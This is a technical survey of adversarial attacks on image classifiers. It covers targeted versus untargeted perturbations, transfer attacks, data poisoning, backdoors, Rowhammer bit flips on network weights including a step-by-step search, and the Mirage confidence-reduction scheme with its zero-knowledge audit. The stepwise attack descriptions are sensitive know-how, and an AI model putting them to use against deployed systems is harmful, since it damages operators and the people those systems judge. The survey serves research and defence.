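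The attack was much harder for some pairs of digits than for others. Zeros, twos and eights were hard to turn into other digits. Ones and sevens were very hard to produce, while zeros, eights and nines were easy. This is probably partly because the attack can only add bright pixels, and it is hard to make a one by adding strokes to another digit.

To measure the difficulty of a pair, Papernot and colleagues define its hardness as

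$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau$$

where $s$ is the original digit, $t$ is the target, and $\varepsilon$ is the average share of pixels that the attack changes to achieve a success rate of $\tau$. They estimate the integral by running the attack with nine different limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. The measure has a flaw, because it only covers success rates that the attack actually reaches. Suppose the attack succeeds on every picture of one pair by changing 4% of the pixels. The hardness is 4%. If it succeeds on only half the pictures of another pair, by changing 6%, and never succeeds on the rest, the hardness is 3%, so the second pair looks easier. With a limit as generous as 38.3%, nearly all the attacks presumably succeeded, and the flaw may not have mattered.

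Hardness can only be measured after the attack, so Papernot and colleagues also propose an estimate that a defender can compute beforehand, which is the share of zeros in the first saliency map. A high share means that few pixels help the attacker at the start, so the target is probably hard to reach. When averaged for each pair of digits, the estimate followed the measured hardness closely enough that they suggest it as a basis for measuring a network's robustness.

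Carlini and Wagner's later attack needed far fewer pixels than the saliency-map attack. On their own digit network, it changed an average of 16 pixels for a random target and 33 for the hardest, compared with 56 and 180 for the saliency-map attack. The older attack couldn't handle ImageNet photographs because it would have to score about $2^{36}$ pairs of pixels at each step.

Both groups also forced chosen labels starting from a blank black image, which is targeted misclassification in the original sense of the term. A person can clearly recognise the digits in the images that Papernot and colleagues made for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their stronger attack, and none of their digits were recognisable. The first attack had apparently added more of each digit to the image than was necessary to produce the target label.

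### Easy targets and hard ones

Carlini and Wagner attack every wrong label to find the easiest and hardest targets, which they call the best and worst case. Their average case is a target chosen at random. An untargeted attack needs a change of the same size as the best case. The table gives the average L2 size of the change, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Every attack succeeded.

| | Wrong labels | Best case | Average case | Worst case | Average ÷ best |
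|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 1.9 |
| ImageNet | 999 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 3.0 |

The last column measures how much harder it is to force a chosen label, and its figures are less exact than they look. The CIFAR-10 ratio is too high because the classifier mislabelled about a fifth of the pictures before any attack. The ImageNet ratio is too low because Carlini and Wagner, to save time, tried only 100 random labels per photograph. For about nine photographs in ten, they never tried the easiest label. The true best case must be below 0.32 and the true worst case above 2.22.

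How much more an image must change for a random target than in the best case also depends on how one measures the change. On ImageNet, a random target required altering 410 pixels, less than half a percent of the photograph, against 48 in the best case. That is 8.5 times as many. In the L-infinity norm, the figures were 0.006 and 0.004, a ratio of only 1.5. This ratio probably understates the difference, because 0.004 is one brightness level out of 255, the smallest change that an image file can store, and the best case could hardly have been lower.

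ImageNet's ratio is higher partly because it has more labels. The best case is a minimum over all the wrong labels, and the nearest one is likely to be closer when there are more of them. Adding labels doesn't make a randomly chosen one closer in this way.

Trying every label as a target is slow, so testers often guess which targets will be easy or hard. For the hardest target, they commonly choose the label that the network ranks last for the photograph. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025) object in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* that this ranking can depend on incidental details such as the background. They choose targets by the meaning of the labels instead. They use a language model to convert the label names to vectors, then compare the vectors to find the most and least similar names for each true label. This gives a fixed table of targets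 that testers can use for any network.

They used three such models and the WordNet database to choose target labels for five attacks on three ImageNet networks. With the most similar label as the target, average success ranged from 46% to 56%, depending on the source of the similarities. With the least similar label, it ranged from 39% to 44%. Their printed formula for targeted success counts attacks that missed the target label, but the figures only make sense if they measure how often attacks reached it. The averages are low because they include weak one-step attacks, so the difference between the most and least similar targets is more informative than the averages themselves.

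About 80% of the pictures changed label with either kind of target, so the choice of target made little difference to whether the attack caused an error. It made a moderate difference to whether the attack caused the intended error. Similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to how hard a label is to force. The label that a language model picks as the most distant isn't necessarily the hardest, so researchers who use it in tests shouldn't claim to cover Carlini and Wagner's worst case.

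### The price of control at different resolutions

In Carlini and Wagner's table, the extra change needed to force a chosen label rather than any wrong one rises with image size, but the subjects, networks and number of labels also differ between rows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues kept the subjects and labels fixed by shrinking the same pictures to four sizes, from 64 by 64 to 400 by 400 pixels. They used three collections: 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, 15,000 photographs of food in 30 classes, and 17,411 AI-generated images in 10 classes, where the task is to name the program that made the image.

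For each collection and size, they trained four network designs in four ways: ordinary training, training on attacked pictures, and training with either JPEG compression or a noise filter in front of the network. They attacked all 192 networks without a target and picked the most robust one for each collection and size. Their comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks uses only these 12.

The researchers measured the mean squared change per pixel value at which 90% of the attacks succeeded. For the average target, it was between 2.2 and 3.9 times as large as for an untargeted attack. For the hardest target, it was between 3.0 and 6.5 times as large. These are ratios of squares, so the table gives their square roots, which are ratios of distance and comparable with Carlini and Wagner's L2 figures. Each cell gives the average target, then the hardest:

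| | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 1.95, 2.50 | 1.82, 2.12 | 1.47, 1.72 | 1.50, 1.77 |
| Food | 1.89, 2.34 | 1.78, 2.24 | 1.71, 2.04 | 1.62, 2.10 |
| AI-generated images | 1.86, 2.54 | 1.51, 1.85 | 1.59, 1.93 | 1.97, 2.55 |

Forcing a chosen label required moving the image at most about two and a half times as far as causing an untargeted misclassification, even for the hardest target. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined every pair of original and target classes and found none for which the attack was practically infeasible.

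The evidence that targeted attacks need smaller perturbations as images get larger is more mixed. The perturbation needed to reach an average target label shrank by about a quarter on the seed images and a seventh on the food images. On the AI-generated images, it shrank and then grew to slightly above its starting size. The researchers attribute this growth to numerical noise, since the perturbations for these images are extremely small.

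Another possible reason is that the most robust network doesn't have the same design at every image size. For the AI-generated images, the design changes twice. The network at 400 by 400 compresses each picture and shrinks it to 224 by 224 before classifying it, so it doesn't use the full resolution. Food is the only collection in which the same design and training were the most robust at all four sizes, and there the difficulty of forcing an average target label falls steadily. Food is therefore the best evidence for the trend, but it covers only one design on one collection.

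Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also point out that the absolute difference between the targeted and untargeted distortion shrinks in every case. This is little evidence of how much harder it is to force a chosen label, because both kinds of attack need less distortion per pixel at higher resolution, and the difference would shrink even if the ratio stayed the same. The comparison also has a small bias because they tuned the step size for the untargeted attacks but fixed it for the targeted ones, which may have slightly overstated the distortion that targeted attacks need.

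### A theorem about the extra cost

The same paper contains a proof that the extra change needed to force a chosen label vanishes as pictures get larger. The proof treats every possible picture with $n$ pixel values as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. If a region fills at least half the cube, the share of the cube further than $\varepsilon$ from that region is at most $e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$, whatever $n$ is. At most about 1% of the cube is therefore further than 1.2 from the region, even though the cube for the cat photograph has a diagonal of length 518.

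If the true label fills less than half of the cube, the wrong labels together fill more than half, so nearly every point is within 1.2 of a wrong label. A single target label may fill much less. Suppose it fills at least a share $V_0$. Then all the points within

$$\varepsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}$$

of it fill at least half of the cube, and the first argument applies again from there. A targeted attacker therefore needs a budget of $\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0$ where an untargeted one needs $\varepsilon$. If the target fills a thousandth of the cube, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1.48 at any resolution.

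The last step is to hold the mean squared change per pixel value, $\gamma$, constant while $n$ grows. The total distance $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\gamma n}$ then grows too, and the ratio of the two budgets is

$$\frac{\varepsilon + \varepsilon_0}{\varepsilon} = 1 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi \gamma n}}$$

which approaches 1. With changes of about two brightness levels per value and the same thousandth of the cube, the ratio is 2.7 for a 64-by-64 picture and 1.27 for a 400-by-400 one.

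The theorem doesn't predict the falling ratios in the table. The extra distance $\varepsilon_0$ never shrinks; it only becomes small relative to a budget $\varepsilon$ that keeps growing, far beyond the 1.2 that was enough for 99% of the cube. With a fixed success rate, as in the experiments, the theorem's $\varepsilon$ stays the same at every resolution, and so does the ratio. For 99% of the cube, the ratio would be (1.2 + 1.48) / 1.2, or about 2.2.

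The theorem guarantees a targeted success with probability at least $1 - U e^{-\pi\gamma n}$, where $U$ is the highest density of the original class anywhere in the cube. It also assumes that $U$ doesn't grow with $n$, an assumption that the researchers' own data violate. Shares of the cube are only informative about real photographs if the photographs are spread fairly evenly through it.

To check this, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues added rotated, cropped and filtered copies of the pictures to get enough of them, then fitted a box around each class. For the vegetable seeds at 96 by 96 pixels, the average box filled about $e^{-80{,}000}$ of the cube. The density inside it must then reach at least $e^{80{,}000}$ somewhere, while the other factor is only about $e^{-9}$ for a typical attack. The resulting lower bound on the probability is a huge negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

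The same measurement undermines the assumption about $V_0$. The researchers argue that an accurate classifier must give each label a substantial share of the cube. But if the real images of a class fit into a fraction $e^{-80{,}000}$ of the cube, a classifier can label them all correctly and give the class almost no room elsewhere. The claim that forcing a chosen label adds only limited difficulty therefore has to rest on the experiments.

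### Queries

An attacker who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs can use much the same methods to force a chosen label as to cause any wrong one. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 query attacks on both goals. MCG performed best on both when the system returned scores, and CISA performed best on both when it returned only labels. Both attacks use a surrogate network to guide the search.

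When the system returns only labels, targeted and untargeted attacks differ in where the attacker can start. The attacker begins with a heavily altered picture that already has an acceptable label, then brings it closer to the original while keeping that label. For an untargeted attack, almost any strong disturbance will do. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derives a pattern of noise from the original photograph without sending any queries. On ResNet-50, moving in that direction changed the label at an average L-infinity distance of 0.078, compared with 0.362 when moving towards a random photograph of another class.

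A targeted attacker usually has to start with the second kind of move, towards a real photograph of the target class. Along that line, the picture can't get the target label before it loses the original one, so 0.362 is a lower estimate of the starting distance, and it is already nearly five times as far out. The classifier's answers are also less useful. Outside the target's region, most small changes still don't produce the target label, so the attacker can't tell which of them helped.

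Untargeted attacks now need far fewer queries than targeted ones. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, Liu and colleagues changed ResNet-50's label for 97.5% of photographs within 1,000 queries, and half of the successful attacks took 36 or fewer. Much of that speed comes from a starting point that works only because any wrong label counts as success, so targeted attacks shouldn't be expected to succeed in as few queries.

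### Transfer

Targeted attacks do worst when the attacker can't query the system, and in the 2017 contest they fell well behind untargeted ones. An untargeted attack transfers if the perturbation makes the second network choose any wrong label, and there may be 999 of those. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region for one particular label, and networks with different designs can place that region in different directions. In ImageNet experiments by Ozbulak and colleagues, which used random target labels, the second network often misclassified the image but didn't choose the target label.

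The better methods keep the perturbation from fitting the surrogate too closely. Zheng and colleagues tested 30 transfer attacks published up to 2023 and found a clear rise in success over seven years. Their best untargeted method, SIA, applies many transformations to each image during the attack, so that the perturbation can't depend on details that a small shift or rescaling would destroy. The best targeted method, Bayesian Attack, varies the surrogate instead, drawing many slightly different versions of the network's weights and looking for a perturbation that works on all of them.

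Zheng and colleagues found that these two methods performed similarly and far better than the others for both goals. They consider methods that retrain the surrogate the most promising, because these methods substantially improved even targeted attacks, although they require more computation. When the researchers combined SIA with several surrogates, untargeted success averaged 78.5%.

### Does the picture then contain the target?

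If a perturbation added real features of the target, other networks should recognise them, and the attack would transfer. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, tested this with contrastive encoders, networks such as CLIP that turn both pictures and texts into lists of numbers and are trained to give a picture and its caption similar lists. They classify a picture by choosing the label whose text has the list most similar to the picture's. Attackers commonly move a picture towards a target text and report the increased similarity as proof that the picture now carries the target's meaning, but they measure that similarity with the same encoder they attacked.

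Yang and Zhou attacked six encoders: ordinary CLIP, four versions of CLIP trained to resist attack (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES), and SigLIP, a similar model. Their objective rewarded similarity to the target text and penalised similarity to the true label's text. They tested the attacked images on a ResNet-50 that was not used in the attack. Their evidence score is the rise in that network's logit for the target relative to the other labels, minus the average rise for 16 randomly chosen labels. The subtraction removes changes that would have favoured any label.

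For comparison, they blended photographs half and half with a real picture of the target, which gave an evidence score of 5.37. The table shows the results with an L-infinity budget of 64/255, for 300 pairs of picture and target per encoder:

| Encoder attacked | Similarity to target text | Evidence score | Target in ResNet-50's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |
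| FARE | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TRADES | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
| PMG | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TeCoA | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |

The attack on ordinary CLIP achieved the highest similarity but left almost nothing that ResNet-50 could recognise. In a separate trial, a longer attack raised the similarity on CLIP from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence score fell from 0.75 to 0.61. Similarity also didn't predict which individual pictures would carry more evidence on ordinary CLIP, though it did so modestly on the robust encoders, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.51.

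Perturbations made on the robust encoders contained some trace of the target. None reached the half-and-half blend's first score, but the blend scored only 4.65 when Yang and Zhou measured it again on other pictures. Three results fall between the blend's two scores: one for PMG and two for TeCoA, which they tested twice. They call these three results inconclusive.

A budget of 64/255 is also very large, four times the highest in the 2017 contest. At 16/255, ResNet-50 ranked the target in its top five for 8% to 14% of the pictures made on the robust encoders. At 4/255, it did so for 1% or fewer of the pictures made on any encoder. Yang and Zhou didn't use methods designed for transfer, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

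This matters to an attacker who needs the chosen label from an unknown network, but not to one who only has to fool a known encoder, because the similarity on that encoder decides the label. The results suggest making the perturbation on a surrogate that resists attack, where small meaningless changes have less effect and the search has to add features that other networks also use. Yang and Zhou do not go as far as giving that explanation, because the encoders they compared were ready-made and may differ in more than their robustness.

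## The same goals pursued through training data and model weights

An attacker who alters one picture mainly has to choose a label, but one who alters the classifier changes its answers to many pictures at once and so must also choose which pictures to affect. Older research on spam filters treated these two choices separately.

Papers on altered models mostly use "targeted" for attacks limited to certain inputs. *ObfusBFA* (2025) describes untargeted attacks on a network's weights as attempts to reduce its overall accuracy. Targeted attacks change the output for specific inputs, such as those of one class, while the network still classifies other inputs correctly.

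### Poisoned training data

An attacker poisons a classifier by tampering with the pictures or labels it learns from. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers overall accuracy, while targeted poisoning causes errors on chosen examples without changing other answers.

Poisoning training data to cause one targeted error can take far fewer changes than lowering overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier gives each new picture the label of the most similar training picture and would always be right without the attack. To make it label one photograph of a stop sign "speed limit", the attacker adds a single near-copy of the photograph with that label. To lower overall accuracy by ten points with random wrong labels, the attacker has to change about a tenth of all the labels, or 5,000 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set. These figures don't apply to neural networks, which average over many examples, but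 a targeted poisoner still has to change the network's predictions in only one small region of image space.

Attackers can also use poisoning to target a classifier's confidence. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack by Lorenz and colleagues in which poisoned training data makes a classifier abstain on many inputs. The operator then has to rely more on people, which is expensive.

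### Backdoors

A backdoor makes a network misbehave only when the picture contains a trigger, such as a small patch or a sticker. To install one by poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the training pictures and changes their labels. The network learns the trigger's effect from those pictures and learns its ordinary task from the rest. In an example from *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), the network classifies speed-limit signs from 20 to 120 km/h as stop signs when they carry the trigger.

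The attacker also chooses a mapping from true labels to wrong ones:

| Mapping | What happens to a picture with the trigger |
|---|---|
| One-to-one | Pictures of one chosen class get one chosen wrong label, and other classes keep theirs |
| All-to-one | Every picture gets the same chosen label |
| All-to-all | Each class gets its own wrong label, for example the next one on the list |

An all-to-one trigger can outweigh the rest of the picture, much as a universal perturbation does, but pictures that already belong to the target class are still labelled correctly. With ten equally common classes, these make up a tenth of the triggered pictures. An all-to-all backdoor gives every triggered picture a wrong label, but the network must still recognise what the picture shows to give the matching wrong label. An attacker who only wants errors can also use an all-to-all mapping, and the payload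 is then untargeted even though every wrong label follows a rule.

A backdoor can require other conditions besides the trigger. In *Poisoning the Pixels*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) study segmentation networks, which label every pixel instead of the whole picture. One of their backdoors makes a car disappear into the road only if the car is red and carries the trigger. They treat what activates a backdoor and what error it causes as independent choices. They also pick original and target classes with similar features, because this makes the attack more effective, so some target labels are easier to force than others in segmentation too.

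### Flipping bits until the network guesses

A trained network's weights are stored in memory as bits, and an attacker can change the network without touching its training by flipping a few of them. The usual method is Rowhammer, in which a program accesses certain memory rows so rapidly that charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips some of their bits. The program needs no special privileges, but it must share the memory hardware with the classifier.

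Some bits matter much more than others. In a weight stored as an 8-bit whole number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by 1, while flipping the highest changes it by 128. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, search for the most damaging bits one at a time:

1. Run a small batch of pictures through the network and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every bit.
2. In each layer, flip the bit with the largest gradient, record the new loss and flip the bit back.
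3. Find the layer where the loss rose most, and flip that layer's bit for good.
4. Repeat until the accuracy is no better than guessing.

Flipping 13 carefully selected bits out of 93 million in ResNet-18 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. Flipping 100 random bits reduced it by less than one percentage point. As with perturbed images, nearly all of the effect came from carefully selecting what to change.

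Later attacks need less data and computation. The one in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) uses no real images and runs the network at most once. It flips the sign of very large weights in the early layers, changing only one weight in each filter because a second flip can partly cancel the first. Two flips removed 99.8% of ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet. For many of the networks tested, even 100,000 random sign flips didn't reliably lower accuracy.

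In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) carried out such an attack on a real NVIDIA A6000 graphics card with a single bit flip. Their networks stored each weight in a 16-bit floating-point format, where switching on the top exponent bit normally multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.05 becomes about 3,277. This flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, while flips in less important bits left it at 80.24% or higher. These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts per network, with error-correcting memory switched off, though about eight attempts were usually enough for the exponent flip.

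### Flipping bits to get a chosen label

With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a network that outputs random labels and one that outputs the same label for every image both have an accuracy of about 0.1%. Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish an untargeted payload from a targeted one that affects every input.

Rakin, He and colleagues (2020), in *T-BFA*, aim for chosen labels, using much the same search with a different loss. One attack sends every picture to a single class. Another sends one class to a chosen wrong label and ignores the effect on everything else. A third, which they call stealthy, tries to spare the other classes by minimising

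$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in S}\,[-\log p_t(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \notin S}\,[-\log p_y(x)]$$

where $S$ is the class under attack, $t$ is the target label and $y$ is the true label. On ImageNet, they chose hens as the class to attack and "goose" as the target.

Bai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Targeted Attack against Deep Neural Networks via Flipping Limited Weight Bits*, make a classifier assign a chosen label to a single unaltered photograph. They flip bits only in the last-layer weights that feed the logits for the photograph's true and target labels, so every other logit stays the same. Their objective also includes a loss that keeps other pictures correctly classified, and they limit the number of flipped bits.

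All of these attacks have results on an 8-bit ResNet-18 for ImageNet. Most of the flip counts are averages:

| Payload | Flips | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label, on every picture | 13 | 0.1% |
| "Goose" on every picture | 32.6 | 0.2% |
| "Goose" on hens, other classes ignored | 16.7 | 32.1% |
| "Goose" on hens, other classes spared | 27.3 | 59.5% |
| A chosen label on one photograph | 7.4 | 0.09 points below the original |

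The unattacked network in the "goose" experiments had 69.2% accuracy, so the stealthy version still lowered accuracy by about ten points. Accuracy fell further on other networks, from 75.5% to 58.3% on ResNet-34 and from 72.0% to 34.0% on the much smaller MobileNet-V2. *T-BFA* attributes this to small networks having less room to satisfy both halves of the objective. The only pair it tested on ImageNet was hens and geese, and it measured success on 25 pictures.

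The drop in accuracy also depends heavily on the pair of classes. On CIFAR-10, the stealthy attack reduced ResNet-20's accuracy from 91.9% to between 31.3% and 88.3%. Rakin and colleagues use the 88.3% result, which took 12.2 bit flips on average, when they compare the attack with earlier methods.

### Is a chosen label cheaper here?

On ResNet-20, *T-BFA* reports that sending every picture to one class took as few as 4 flips, against 28 for the untargeted attack. *RA-BNN* (2021) found the same order on three networks with 4-bit weights:

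| Network | Any wrong label | One label for every picture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 25 flips | 4 flips |
| ResNet-18 | 30 flips | 21 flips |
| VGG | 26 flips | 13 flips |

A network that gives every picture the same label is only as accurate as guessing, so ruining accuracy can't require more flips than forcing one label everywhere. The untargeted search must therefore have missed shorter solutions, and this result doesn't show a true reversal of the order of difficulty seen with altered pictures. Perhaps the untargeted search's flips push towards different wrong labels and partly counteract each other, whereas flips that all favour one label add up.

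The published figures aren't consistent either. In the 2019 paper, an untargeted attack on an 8-bit ResNet-20 needed only 7 to 17 flips. On ImageNet's ResNet-18, the untargeted attack needed fewer flips than the targeted one, 13 against 32.6. Each of these numbers is best read as the result of a particular search.

### Control needs precise hardware

Most flip counts also assume that the attacker can flip exactly the bits the search selects. *ROBBIN* (2026) challenges this assumption on the grounds that only about 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, in locations that vary by device, and that hammering flips other bits as well. Those stray flips can help an attacker who wants to ruin accuracy, but they are a serious problem for one who has to leave most answers correct.

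*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an untargeted attack that exploits this tolerance. Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep a few small groups of numbers at higher precision, including the biases, which are constants added to a layer's outputs. Flipping almost any bit in these numbers can do damage, so the attacker doesn't need to know the weights or hit a particular bit.

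If one memory cell in 100 million is vulnerable and the attacker can search one gibibyte, the calculated chance of finding a vulnerable cell for one exact bit is 0.26%, compared with at least 94.8% for any bit in the groups the attack targets. On a real computer, the median attack lowered ResNet50's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 96% to 21%.

Ordinary memory is more vulnerable. An earlier survey of 40 modules found a median of 33 vulnerable cells per million, and at that rate the same calculation puts the chance of flipping one exact bit at over 99%. The difficulty is then flipping several exact bits without flipping others, so a payload that needs only one flip is especially useful.

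A backdoor can now be installed with a single bit flip. *TBT* (2019) claims to be the first work to install one by changing a few weights after deployment. In *T-BFA*'s test on ResNet-20, TBT needed 199 flips and left accuracy at 82.0%. In 2025, Li and colleagues installed a backdoor in full-precision networks with one flip. *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li et al., 2025) did the same in quantized networks, whose weights are stored at low precision. The attack on quantized networks succeeded 98.9% of the time on average, with an average accuracy loss of 0.0% on clean pictures.

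The trigger probably explains much of this advantage over the hen attack. It marks the pictures to be misclassified, so the altered network doesn't have to distinguish hens from every other bird. But the attacker has to get the trigger into each of those pictures.

### Mirage: training a network to be unsure

Rabanser and colleagues show how the owner of a classifier could use confidence reduction against the people it is used on. In their example, a lender wants to avoid a group of applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender trains its model to give low-confidence predictions for that group, so the system abstains from deciding their applications. The applicants then face long reviews or extra requirements, officially because their cases are uncertain.

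Their method, Mirage, starts from a network that is already trained and calibrated. The operator chooses a group $U$ and continues training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x,y) = \begin{cases} -\log p_y(x) & \text{if } x \notin U \\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,q\big) & \text{if } x \in U \end{cases}$$

Outside the group this is the ordinary cross-entropy. Inside it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence pulls the output $p(x)$ towards a nearly uniform distribution $q$, in which the true label has probability

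$$\varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{K}$$

and each other label has $(1-\varepsilon)/K$. With 20 labels and $\varepsilon = 0.15$, the true label gets 19% and every other label about 4%. Cheng and colleagues' attack on single images has an optimum of exactly this form, with $\varepsilon = 1/(1+\lambda)$, but Mirage builds it into the weights.

The true label's lead of $\varepsilon$ is essential because without it, anyone checking accuracy would notice a drop. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the target favours no label, and accuracy inside the chosen group fell to between 6% and 9% in the image experiments.

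In one of these experiments, a ResNet-18 sorted CIFAR-100 pictures into 20 broad classes, and Mirage made it unsure about willows, one of five kinds of tree. In the other, a ResNet-50 sorted the faces in the UTKFace collection into 12 age bands, and the chosen group was white men. Both used $\varepsilon = 0.15$. Where a cell has two figures, they are before and after the attack:

| | CIFAR-100, willows | UTKFace, white men |
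|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the pictures | 1.0% | 22.9% |
| Accuracy on all pictures | 83.98%, 83.92% | 56.91%, 56.98% |
| Accuracy on the group | 91.98%, 92.15% | 61.68%, 61.75% |
| Intended confidence on the group | 19% | 22% |
| ECE | 0.066, 0.182 | 0.067, 0.173 |
| Gap in the bin that Mirage targets | 0.585 | 0.329 |

Accuracy hardly changed, even within the group. But the network now classifies about 92% of willows correctly with about 19% confidence, and that mismatch reveals the attack.

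### How Confidential Guardian exposes it

An auditor could measure the mismatch directly if the operator handed over the network, but operators want to keep their weights secret. They could also show the auditor an honest network and use another one on customers. Confidential Guardian deals with both problems through zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it:

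1. The operator commits to a network, which fixes its weights without disclosing them.
2. The auditor supplies reference pictures with known labels.
3. The operator proves that the committed network really produced its outputs for those pictures.
4. The protocol sorts the predictions into confidence bins and compares accuracy with average confidence in each one.
5. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below a public threshold.

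The same kind of proof can show that the confidence scores customers receive come from the committed network. The calibration test is still needed, because an operator can always construct a valid network with artificially low confidence in a chosen region, as Rabanser and colleagues prove.

Testing each bin matters when the group is small. Willows make up 1% of the pictures, so a gap of 0.73 between the network's accuracy on them and its intended confidence would add only about 0.007 to the ECE of an otherwise perfectly calibrated network. That is below the 0.01 to 0.03 that the paper suggests an auditor might tolerate.

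This also makes the reported 0.116 rise in CIFAR-100's ECE puzzling, because changing the confidence of 1% of the pictures can move the ECE by at most 0.02. Either the extra training changed the network's confidence in many other pictures, or the figure is not the ordinary ECE on the full test set. The gap in the targeted bin is better evidence of Mirage's effect on willows.

An operator can make the attack harder to detect by raising $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the gap in the targeted bin fell to 0.122 on CIFAR-100 and 0.091 on UTKFace. The group's confidence scores then overlap more with everyone else's, so a threshold no longer separates the group from the rest. For the age classifier, the target confidence at this setting is 82% in a group where the network is right only 62% of the time, so the attack would not be confidence reduction.

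The audit misses the attack if the reference pictures include too few members of the group, so an auditor has to guess whom the operator might want to exclude. Networks can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. For the age classifier, the audit requires an estimated 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of communication per picture. At that rate, the 4,741 reference pictures would take about 18 days on the laptop used for the benchmarks and require transferring 6 terabytes.

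### Persistence, reach and the attacker's position

Unlike an altered picture, a flipped bit in the weights keeps affecting later predictions until the correct value is restored, for example by reloading the weights from a clean copy. Reloading doesn't remove a backdoor that came from poisoned data or the lower confidence that Mirage causes, because the saved weights already encode both.

Further training may undo some damage, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is still active. Abumandour and colleagues retrained six networks for 50 passes through the data while CoarseHammer flipped up to four bits per pass. Four of the networks fell to the accuracy of guessing in every run, and the other two fell from over 94% to averages of 16.4% and 24.6%. Because the flipping never stopped, the experiment doesn't show how well a network would recover after an attack ended.

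As *T-BFA* points out, one change to the weights can affect every later input, whereas most image attacks need a new calculation for each picture. A backdoor also takes one change to the network, but every picture the attacker wants misclassified must contain a trigger. Changing the weights can also cause a single photograph to be misclassified without altering it, so the file contains nothing suspicious and the person who submits it may have no part in the attack.

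These attacks also differ in who can carry them out. Someone who alters pictures only needs to submit them or put something in front of a camera. A poisoner has to get material into the training set, and a Rowhammer attacker has to run a program on the right machine. The victim in both cases is the network's operator, but in Mirage the operator is the attacker, who has full control of the network and can change any number of weights. Mirage's victims are the people whose pictures or applications the network processes.

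## Who notices which attack

Whether an attack is stealthy depends on who might notice it, because the same attack can be obvious to one observer and invisible to another. A person looking at the altered picture sees its pixels, while an automated detector checks the picture, or the network's response to it, for signs of tampering. An operator watches the system's statistics, and a user sees only the output.

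### A person looking at the picture

People rarely notice very small perturbations. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged whether photographs of birds had been altered. They did poorly at the smallest L-infinity budgets, but recognised most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) adds noise to photographs of faces to stop image generators from imitating them, and volunteers did no better than chance at 4/255.

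*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports much lower detection rates for an attack on models that answer questions about pictures. Participants knew that some pictures were altered but picked out only 27.4% of the altered ones at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

One reason for the difference may be that people in the bird survey saw five versions of each photograph and could compare them. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), people noticed noise-based attacks 62.0% of the time when the original was beside the altered picture, but 49.4% when they saw the altered picture alone. A reviewer at work normally has no original for comparison. Even without the original, people noticed 89.0% of backdoor triggers that took the form of a patch.

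Whether people notice an attack depends on the pattern of the change as well as its size. In a second test for *Pushing the Frontier*, participants saw pictures from four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. They selected 84% of the pictures from one attack but only about 30% of those from two others. These percentages are useful only for ranking the attacks, because all 40 pictures were altered and each participant had to select exactly 20.

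Unrestricted attacks, such as FilterFool, are not limited to small changes to the image. *SCOOTER* (2025) collected more than 30,000 ratings of pictures altered by such attacks and found that people easily tell them from authentic ones, contrary to some researchers' claims that people can't see the changes.

None of these results compares payloads. A person sees the size and pattern of a change, so the payload matters only through the change it requires. An attacker with full access to the network can make even a targeted attack too small to see. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ImageNet, for example, reached random targets with changes of about one and a half brightness levels. Even confidence reduction can be visible when the attacker lacks that access. The black-box attacks by Obadinma and colleagues could change each value by up to 13 levels, more than the budget at which most people in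 the bird survey noticed. The attacker's access therefore seems to matter more than the payload to whether a person notices an attack.

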